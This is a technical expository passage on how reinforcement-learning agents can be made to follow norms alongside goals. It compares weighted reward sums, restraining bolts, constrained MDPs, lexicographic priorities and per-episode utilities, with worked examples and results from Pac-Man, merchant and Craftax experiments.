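For the policies A (10, 0), B (7, 6), C (2, 8) and D (4, 6.8), M is 8 and δ is 8 − 6.8 = 1.2, so any β above M/δ, about 6.7, makes C the best. The exact threshold is 2.5, the largest ratio of goal gain to norm loss among the alternatives to C (8/8 for A, 5/2 for B and 2/1.2 for D). The bound is higher because it combines the goal value of A with the norm value of D, and no policy has both.

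In the burning warehouse, M is at most 7.5 (75 steps at 0.1 each). If the norm reward were exactly 1 per rescue and γ were 1, δ would be 1 for any given starting layout. A β above 7.5 would then make an optimal robot save everyone it could, although a β of about 2 would be enough.

### When δ is very small

The bound can be very large, because δ includes differences that hardly anyone would care about. In the corridor example, going left first completes each of two rescues one step sooner but reaches the goal tile four steps later. At γ = 0.999, the earlier rescues add about 0.002 to the norm value, while the four lost steps on the tile are worth about 0.4. The robot therefore goes left first only if β is above about 200. A designer who wants every worker saved, but doesn't mind a delay of one step, has no reason to set β that high.

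Risk has a similar effect. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so a car that puts this norm strictly first stays in the garage. If a trip earns a reward of 1, a collision carries a norm penalty of 1 and driving raises the chance of a collision by one in a million, the car stays in the garage at any β above a million. The theorem still holds, since staying put is the ethical-optimal policy, but the car has little practical use.

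Neufeld saw this happen in a version of Pac-Man that forbade eating ghosts. She trained one agent with a method that ranks the norm strictly above the goal without using weights. In a larger maze with two ghosts, that agent stayed where it started, because it couldn't break the norm there. An agent trained with a weighted sum won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game.

### What training does to the guarantee

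The theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained agent may not have one. Dargasz explains that the guarantee applies once the agent has learned a good enough approximation of the optimal policy. In the garbage game with β = 0.71, using the bin scores 0.59 + 0.71·2.4 ≈ 2.29 and ignoring it scores 2.27, so an error of about 1% could reverse the order. At β = 1.7, which is the M/δ bound for this game, the lead grows from 0.02 to 2.4.

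Much larger weights cause a different problem, because they amplify noise in the norm return until it hides differences in goal value. Suppose two policies have the same norm value, their goal values differ by 1, and the norm return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm then needs about 8β² runs of each policy to estimate the difference between their total returns with a standard error of 0.5. That is 50 runs at β = 2.5, about 360 at 6.7 and 80,000 at 100. Estimating the goal return separately removes this noise from the goal estimate, but the agent still multiplies any error in its norm estimate by β when it chooses an action.

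In Neufeld's smaller test, Pac-Man played on a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost, and each agent trained for 9,000 games. The agent trained on the weighted sum still ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without the norm. When a supervising program also blocked forbidden actions during play, the figure fell to 0.001 and the agent won more often. Most of the remaining violations were therefore avoidable, so the agent had not learned an ethical policy.

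Neufeld also proves that the set of ethical policies is the same whatever the penalty for a violation, and concludes that the size of the penalty is irrelevant. That conclusion holds only if the designer can choose the weight after the penalty is set. At a fixed weight, a smaller penalty lowers the norm's effective weight, so the agent may break the norm.

### Errors in the norm values

Errors in the norm values are harder to overcome. Suppose each policy's estimated norm value is wrong by up to ε. In the worst case, the estimate is ε too low for the best policy and ε too high for the second best, so the best policy is sure to stay ahead only if δ > 2ε. The bound then becomes M/(δ − 2ε).

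With ε = 0.5, the bound for the four policies rises from 6.7 to 40, and the β needed rises from 2.5 to 10. With ε = 0.7, the estimates could be 7.3 for C and 7.5 for D. Since D also has the higher goal value, no weight would then make the agent choose C. Raising β would only make the agent follow the mistaken ranking more strictly.

A very high weight limits the damage to the norm, because the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best. But the loss on the goal can be as large as M. If two policies are equally good on the norm but their estimates differ by 0.01, the difference is worth 10 units of goal return at β = 1,000. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) discusses similar instability in a related rule from fairness research, where small perturbations can change which solution comes first.

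This makes ethical embedding a poor fit for norm rewards learned with AIRL. A trained network almost never gives two different policies exactly the same norm value, so the goal reward has almost no ties to break. At a high enough β, the agent maximises the learned reward, which in the ideal case means imitating the demonstrators and ignoring the goal. The loss of goal time at high weights in Peschl's sweep is consistent with this. A designer could avoid the problem by treating policies with nearly equal norm values as tied. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) do this without weights.

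### Restraining bolts

If people can write a norm down, the agent can count violations instead of estimating them. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) builds on the restraining bolt, a technique that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. The designer writes each rule as a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "until" and "eventually". A program turns the formula into an automaton that tracks the run and detects when the formula becomes true. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state, so a rule can depend on what happened earlier.

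The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying rules. This works badly for conditional norms, such as stopping when pedestrians are at a crossing. The agent counts as satisfying this rule whenever no pedestrians are there, so the reward acts like a positive constant added at every step and encourages the agent to prolong the run and do nothing. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by the researchers, in some scenarios the agent either ignores the norms or procrastinates in this way, whatever the size of the rewards. "Normative" restraining bolts therefore use formulas that describe violations and subtract a penalty for each violation.

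These bolts can represent norms that are awkward to express as simple penalties on actions, such as deadlines, permissions that create exceptions to prohibitions, and contrary-to-duty obligations. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as a duty to slow down when the car behind is already too close, applies only after the agent has broken another norm.

The 2025 paper also orders the norms by importance. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a reward of −1 per violation, so its value is minus the expected discounted number of violations. The goal has weight 1, and each norm i has a weight rᵢ. To define a prioritised compliance policy, Neufeld and colleagues start with the policies that violate the most important norm least, keep those among them that violate the second norm least, and continue down the list. They prove that such a policy always exists, even if the norms conflict.

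To find the weights, the method first computes the set of policies that are optimal for some positive weights, as in ethical embedding. It then solves a linear program to find the smallest total penalty that puts the desired policy ahead of every other policy in the set by a chosen margin. Any policy that is optimal under these weights minimises violations in the required order. The smallest penalties leave the desired policy only slightly ahead, so a designer who expects training errors should choose a large margin.

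### The travelling merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market on the other side of a map. Some areas are dangerous because bandits attack there. In the first case study, the merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, the merchant circles near home until time runs out, because the way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With both norms, it crosses the first dangerous area to arrive in time but avoids the second, even though the route through it offers more resources.

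The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The norm against entering dangerous areas is less important but has the larger penalty, probably because each penalty also has to outweigh what the merchant would gain from the violation. A norm's weight doesn't show how important it is.

In the second case study, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but, if attacked in one, must give up its goods. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods when attacked. The penalty for entering a dangerous area is about a twentieth of its earlier value, although that norm is the same. The other norm is different, and the environment now forces the merchant to move towards the market. A designer would have to recompute the penalties after any such change.

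In the third case study, the norms change during a run. Cutting wood is forbidden, with a penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps a merchant without wood may cut some. The merchant leaves the first tree alone, takes wood from the second, and then obeys the prohibition again. Because the agent learns separate values for each norm, the designer can suspend a norm without retraining by setting its weight to zero. The resulting policy may not always be the best one, since the agent learned its other values while the norm was in force.

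The main drawback is the time and memory needed to compute the weights. In the first case study, which had two norms and a small map, this took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

### Searching for weights with deep RL

The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues replaces this calculation with a search. They combine normative restraining bolts with PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. For each set of norms, an optimisation program tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. At each combination, it trains five agents and scores them by

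(share of the maximum game score) + Σ bᵏ·(share of possible violations avoided)

The sum runs over the norms, and k is a norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. A very large b makes the score put the norms in strict order of importance, for the same reason that a β above M/δ puts the norm before the goal. Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10, so that a large improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a more important one. For one set of norms, raising b further barely improved compliance with the more important norm and led to many more violations of the other. The designer still has to choose a trade-off, but can state it as shares of violations avoided, which are easier to judge than raw penalties.

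They tested the method in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while the "hungry" norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100. When both apply, "hungry" has priority. The figures are averages over 20 trained agents:

| Norms | Algorithm | "Vegan" violations per game | "Hungry" violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
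| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Both | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |

The highest possible score without eating ghosts is about 995, so the "vegan" agents' scores are better than they look. When both norms apply, an agent does best by eating exactly one ghost, and PPO comes close to this. DQN mostly avoids ghosts, breaks the more important norm in about 40% of games, and rarely wins.

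In the search with only the "vegan" norm, raising the penalty reduced both violations and the score until both levelled off. With both norms, too high a penalty for eating ghosts led to more violations of "hungry", and high penalties for either norm lowered the score. So when several norms conflict, making every penalty very large is not a safe default.

When agents learned from images instead of a list of game features, training on both norms failed. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the "hungry" penalty, which makes it hard for the agent to connect a penalty at 100 points with its earlier decision not to eat a ghost, especially when eating one brings an immediate penalty. The search also takes a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so 500 such agents would need about 2,500 core-hours.

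### Written norms and learned norms

The norms in these experiments are written rules, which have several advantages over a reward learned from demonstrations. People can read and debate a rule before training starts, and an auditor can count how often the agent broke it. Two policies without violations have exactly the same norm value, so the goal reward can determine which one ranks higher. The designer can also add an exception without collecting new demonstrations.

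But written rules require someone to know the norm and state it completely, which is the difficulty that led Peschl to learn norms from behaviour. They also need a labelling function, which determines the facts that hold in each state, such as whether Pac-Man has just eaten a blue ghost. A game program can supply these labels, but a robot would have to infer them from camera images, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that mistakes would lead to unjustified or missing penalties. For a norm such as "help people in need", the main difficulty would be recognising who needs help, and errors in the labels would reintroduce the kind of error that ε represents.

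## Alternatives to a weighted sum: constraints, priorities and nonlinear utilities

A very large weight can put a norm first, but the agent still adds the norm and goal rewards together, and the designer still has to find the right weight. The designer can instead limit how much the agent may violate the norm, or let the goal decide only between actions that are about equally good on the norm. A nonlinear utility can make the second violation in a run count much more than the first.

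### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with an additional cost function c and a limit d. The agent has to

maximise J_goal(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] is the expected discounted cost. With several norms, c and d are vectors, and the policy has to meet every limit. If the cost is the negative of the norm reward, a limit of d on the cost is the same as a minimum norm return of −d.

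If the robot must choose among the earlier policies A (10, 0), B (7, 6), C (2, 8) and D (4, 6.8) without randomising, and needs a norm return of at least 6.5, only C and D qualify. It follows D, which has the higher goal return. Peschl observes that a CMDP contains an implicit ordering. The agent must meet the limit however much goal reward it gives up, but gains nothing by staying further below the limit. A limit of one violation per run therefore permits the agent to commit one.

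### When weights recover the constrained optimum

Peschl asks when a weighted sum could have found the same policy. He treats −c as a second reward and proves that if the CMDP has an optimal policy, at least one of its optimal policies is Pareto-optimal. Any policy that dominates an optimal policy has no higher cost, so it also meets the limit. Its goal return cannot be higher, because the original policy is optimal, so it must have the same goal return at a lower cost. This makes it optimal too, so the optimal policy with the lowest cost cannot be dominated and is Pareto-optimal.

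This implies his theorem that if every Pareto-optimal policy is in the CCS, then for any limit with a constrained optimum, there are weights for which such an optimum also maximises the weighted sum. The condition matters because D solves the constrained problem above but does not maximise the weighted sum for any weights. Peschl adds that designers usually don't know the shape of the Pareto front in advance.

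In a finite discounted MDP, randomised policies make the front convex, as shown earlier, so the theorem's condition always holds. A Lagrange multiplier supplies the weight. This is a number β, at least zero, that puts a price on the cost:

L(π, β) = J_goal(π) − β·(J_c(π) − d)

The goal return and the cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the CMDP is a linear program. If some policy meets the limit, linear programming duality guarantees a β for which every constrained optimum also maximises L. The term βd is the same for all policies, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with w = β/(1 + β).

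The reverse is not true, because other policies may also maximise L. If the robot can randomise, the best way to reach a norm return of 6.5 is to follow B on 75% of runs and C on the rest, which gives (5.75, 6.5). The multiplier is 2.5, and with that weight B, C and the mixture all score 22. A solver given the weight but not the required norm return has no basis for choosing between them. It may return B, which misses the requirement, or C, which exceeds it but earns 3.75 units less goal return than the mixture.

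### Setting a limit instead of a price

An algorithm can search for the multiplier during training. In one of the methods that Singh and colleagues tested, the agent maximises the game reward minus β times the cost, and each policy update is followed by the adjustment

β ← β + η·(Ĉ − d)

Here Ĉ is the average cost of recent runs and η is a step size. The algorithm keeps β between zero and a fixed maximum. When the agent commits too many violations, the penalty for each violation rises. The designer only has to set the limit, which is often easier than choosing a penalty.

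The search may not settle if the optimum is a mixture. While β is below 2.5, the robot in the example prefers B and misses the requirement, so β rises. Once β is above 2.5, the robot prefers C and β falls. The average over training can then meet the requirement even though the final policy does not.

A limit also protects the norm when the goal reward grows. Suppose the required norm return is 5, so the robot follows B on five runs out of six and A on the sixth. If A's goal return doubled to 20, the multiplier would rise from 0.5 to about 2.2 and the robot would behave the same way. With w fixed at 0.5, the robot would switch from B to A.

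However, the protection covers only the average norm return. If the goal return of A rose to 1,000, the robot would do best to follow A, which ignores the norm, on 37.5% of runs and C on the others. Its average norm return would still be 5.

### Limits on a learned cost

Peschl's main argument against CMDPs concerns norms that the agent has to learn. In his example, action 1 has a cost of 0, and action 2 has a cost of 1 but earns more reward. The true limit is 0.5, so the agent should take action 1. The agent sees only estimates of the two costs, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It takes action 2 if that action's estimated cost is within the limit, and action 1 if only action 1's estimate is. If both estimates exceed the limit, it has no permissible action.

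For a limit of d̂, the probability of choosing correctly is

[1 − Φ((d̂ − 1)/σ)]·Φ(d̂/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The best choice of d̂ is 0.5. Even then, the agent is right with a probability of only 0.71 at σ = 0.5 and 0.48 at σ = 1. Peschl concludes that multi-objective optimisation suits uncertain and conflicting norms better.

He does not calculate how a weighted sum would do on the same problem. Suppose action 2 earns 1 more than action 1, the goal has weight 1 and the cost has weight 2. The agent then chooses action 1 if action 2's estimated cost is more than 0.5 higher, which happens with probability Φ(0.5/(σ√2)). The table also includes a constrained agent that takes the action with the lower estimated cost when neither estimate is within the limit.

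| Method | Correct at σ = 0.5 | Correct at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Weighted sum | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Limit of 0.5 with a fallback | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The weighted sum does better than the plain constrained agent, but it still fails often. Its advantage comes entirely from always choosing an action, and giving the constrained agent a simple fallback removes most or all of that advantage. At σ = 0.5, the weighted sum takes the forbidden action 24% of the time, compared with 16% for the plain constrained agent. A higher cost weight would improve the weighted sum's results, but only because the lower-cost action happens to be the right one here.

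Peschl also extends the argument to long runs, where a new error enters at every step. He gives the variance of the total discounted error as σ²/(1 − γ), but it should be σ²/(1 − γ²), because discounting multiplies the error at step t by γᵗ and its variance by γ²ᵗ. At γ = 0.999 the correct value is about half the printed one.

A more important problem is that a trained network repeats the same error whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. At γ = 0.999, the discounted sum of independent errors has a standard deviation of about 22σ because they partly cancel, while a fixed error of size σ at every step adds up to 1,000σ.

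A better reason to be wary of learned limits is that AIRL can easily add a constant offset to the learned norm reward. When all runs have the same length, this offset doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, but it can change which policies meet a limit, which depends on the absolute norm return. In the warehouse, an offset of 0.07 per step changes the norm return by about 5, as much as five rescues would if each were worth 1.

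The designer could avoid this by requiring the agent to achieve, for example, 90% of the improvement in norm return from a random policy to the imitation policy. This requirement doesn't depend on the scale or offset of the learned reward. Peschl suggests learning the cost function and the limit together, but he knew of no work that had done so for general cost functions.

### Inferring what is forbidden

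Other methods infer a set of forbidden states instead of a cost. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, do this for demonstrators who have different preferences but obey the same prohibitions. Unlike MORAL, their algorithm doesn't need to know who produced which demonstration. It repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of demonstrator.
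2. It fits reward weights for each type by maximum-entropy IRL.
3. It considers states that nobody visited, and marks a state as forbidden if doing so makes the recorded trajectories sufficiently more probable.

Forbidding a state rules out every path through it, so the remaining paths become more probable. Suppose two routes are equally attractive and all 20 demonstrators take the left one. Forbidding the right route raises the probability of each recorded path from 0.5 to 1, which increases the average log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the threshold for this gain were 0.5, the algorithm would mark the right route as forbidden. A single demonstrator who went left would produce the same average gain, although one choice is far weaker evidence than 20.

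Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with two simulated experts, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. For yes-or-no constraints, an error of 0.027 means fewer than one wrong cell in 25.

Modelling two types of expert seems to add little to this accuracy. In a separate test over 50 sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied. The algorithm also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to go there, which is again the problem of telling a norm from a habit. Because only unvisited states can become forbidden, the algorithm will miss a forbidden state if even one careless demonstrator enters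 it. The method cannot represent norms that people usually follow but sometimes break, such as speed limits.

### Priorities with a tolerance

Lexicographic methods learn separate values for the norm and the goal and never add them. In the version from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent finds the highest norm value among its actions, discards every action whose norm value is more than a tolerance τ below it, and takes the remaining action with the highest goal value.

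Suppose three actions have norm values of −0.02, −0.03 and −1, and goal values of 1, 5 and 9. The agent takes the first action with no tolerance and the second with a tolerance of 0.05. It never takes the third, however high that action's goal value is. During learning, the agent also has to assume that its later choices will follow the same rule. Otherwise its goal values would include rewards from violations it will never commit.

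The tolerance keeps the car from staying in the garage to avoid a tiny risk of collision. If driving lowers the norm value by one millionth, even a tolerance of 0.001 lets the car leave. But an agent that gives up the full tolerance τ at every step can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) of norm value in total, which is 5 units for τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The agent will also accept any norm loss within the tolerance for a negligible gain on the goal.

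In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) tested the approach in Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. A program for logical reasoning about obligations checked each action for violations. In a small maze with one ghost, he trained five agents of each kind for 19,000 games and tested each for 1,000. The highest possible score without eating the ghost is 599.

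| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table, no norm | 82% | 526 | 586 |
| DQN, no norm | 95% | 735 | 993 |
| Lexicographic Q-learning with a table | 95% | 556 | 37 |
| Lexicographic DQN | 95% | 545 | 1.2 |

The lexicographic DQN almost never broke the norm and won as often as the ordinary DQN. Schiehl also compared agents after 9,000 training games, the number Neufeld had used for her weighted sum. Neufeld's agent ate 142 ghosts per 1,000 games, the lexicographic agent with a table ate 118, and the lexicographic DQN ate none. The priority rule made little difference with a table, so most of the improvement seems to depend on the neural network.

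In a larger maze with two ghosts, the lexicographic DQN won only 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, while an ordinary DQN without the norm won 17% and ate 1,080. Both agents had trained for just 9,000 games, and an ordinary DQN won 68% after 54,000, so the test is weak evidence about priority rules. A priority rule also depends on accurate norm values, which the agent had not learned here.

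Schiehl also built a maze that Pac-Man could not win, in which eating the orange ghost was a lesser violation than eating the blue one. When the lexicographic agent could stand still, it did so in every game and lost without eating anything. When Schiehl forced it to move towards one of the ghosts, it always ate the orange one.

Explicit rules don't always produce better compliance than penalties. Neufeld and colleagues compared their penalty-trained agents with published results for two methods that use explicit rules and a model of the game to plan around violations. The penalty-trained agents ate 0.005 to 0.009 ghosts per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the planning methods. They used more training experience but didn't need a model of the game.

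### Judging each run on its own

Suppose one agent commits one violation in every run, while another commits ten violations in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Both average one violation per run. If their average goal returns are also equal, any linear weighting gives them the same score, and both meet or both exceed any limit on expected violations.

Suppose one agent commits one violation in every run, and another commits ten violations in one run out of ten. Both average one violation per run, but a utility function u applied to each run's totals can separate them. If G is the vector of total rewards in a run, the agent maximises E[u(G)], the average utility of its runs, instead of u(E[G]), the utility of its average totals. If v is the number of violations in a run and u = −v², the first agent scores −1 and the second −10. If u is −1 for any run with a violation and 0 otherwise,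 the first agent scores −1 and the second −0.1. Choosing u therefore means judging whether it is worse to spread violations out or to concentrate them.

RL algorithms need a reward at every step, so Singh and colleagues give the agent the change in utility:

rₜᵘ = u(Rₜ) − u(Rₜ₋₁)

where Rₜ is the vector of rewards collected up to and including step t. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave u(G), provided that u is zero at the start. The agent also has to observe its running totals, because the right action may depend on how many violations it has already committed. The cancellation is exact only at γ = 1. The researchers trained with γ = 0.99 and estimate that this changed the game returns by up to 3 or 4 points.

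Their utility for a budget of k violations is

u = S(12·(k + 0.5 − v))·R_game − v

where R_game is the total game reward and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around x = 0. With a budget of one and a game reward of 34, the utility is 34 without violations, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. The first violation costs about 1 point and the second about 35.

### Testing it in Craftax

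Singh and colleagues compared this utility with a weighted sum, a constraint with an adjustable multiplier, and fixed penalties that in some versions also ended the run. They used three norms in Craftax: not killing harmless creatures, not cutting more than eight units of wood, and not attacking hostile creatures more than five tiles away. Each agent trained for a billion steps, with three training runs per setting. They then tested all agents in the same environment, which counted violations without penalising them or ending the run.

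The harmless-creatures norm gave the clearest results. An agent trained without it had an average game return of 37.1 and killed at least one such creature in 95% of its episodes. These are the three agents that the researchers compared most closely:

| Method | Average game return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
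|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Constraint (limit of 0.5 per episode) | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Utility per episode (budget of one) | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The weighted-sum agent's worst episodes look much worse than the others', partly because it made a different trade-off, earning a higher return and committing violations almost twice as often on average. The constrained agent is a better comparison for the agent with the per-episode utility, because their averages nearly match. The difference between those two agents' worst episodes is in the expected direction but small.

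The gap was larger for the limit on wood. At similar game returns, the constrained agent committed more than one violation in 55% of episodes, while the agent with the per-episode utility did so in 10%. But the researchers call this a weaker test, since the second agent had little incentive to use its budget, and one training run collapsed. The results for the third norm were uninformative, because even an agent without it almost never attacked from a distance.

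In a control experiment, Singh and colleagues found that seeing the running totals was not enough to improve behaviour. When they gave the totals to an agent with a weighted sum, its worst episodes remained about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted agent with a similar return. The agent with the per-episode utility controlled individual episodes more strictly than the constrained agent, without a measurable further loss of game return. It scored 2.9 points less than the agent without the norm, and the constrained agent scored 2.7 less, a difference well within the uncertainty.

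The researchers argue that evaluations should report the whole distribution of violations, because averages, like all statistics linear in the occupancy measure, cannot show differences between individual runs. Other statistics can, such as the share of runs over budget or the average of the worst tenth. If a new method appears to beat well-chosen weights on both average return and average violations, the weights were probably tuned badly.

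This argument depends on what the state contains. If the state records the number of violations so far, the probability that a run exceeds a budget is linear in the occupancy measure, so a designer could use a CMDP to limit it. A penalty or limit on the plain count of violations still cannot separate the two agents in the earlier example.

The ethical part of the argument also does not hold in general. Good conduct does not undo harm, whether the two occur in the same episode or in different ones. Over ten runs, both agents in the example kill ten creatures. Concentrating the harm is worse only if there is a further reason, such as that all ten violations affect the same person or that the damage grows faster than the number of violations.

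### Which norms suit which method

Weights fit norms about helping, because people already trade off helping against other uses of their time. A limit on expected cost fits norms about rates, such as a cap on noise or energy use. A noisy day followed by a quiet one may be acceptable, so the average is the right thing to control. Singh and colleagues recommend simpler methods based on averages for such long-run budgets.

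A strict priority or a rule that removes the forbidden actions suits prohibitions that the agent can always obey, such as not pushing people off a bridge. If every useful action carries some risk, the designer needs a tolerance or a limit on the probability of harm. A utility for each run is more suitable for norms that protect a particular person in each run, such as a patient during a treatment, because treating the next patient better does not compensate the first.

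Methods that suit a norm in principle may be hard to use when the agent has to learn the norm from people. A weighted sum needs only differences in the norm reward, while a limit also needs its absolute level, and a priority rule needs a tolerance larger than the errors in the learned reward. A nonlinear utility needs evidence about how much worse several violations are than one, and demonstrators who obey the norm provide none. Singh and colleagues saw this when they fitted a utility to comparisons between recorded episodes, none of which contained more than one violation of the norm about distant attacks. The fitted utility rated three violations of that norm as better than one.
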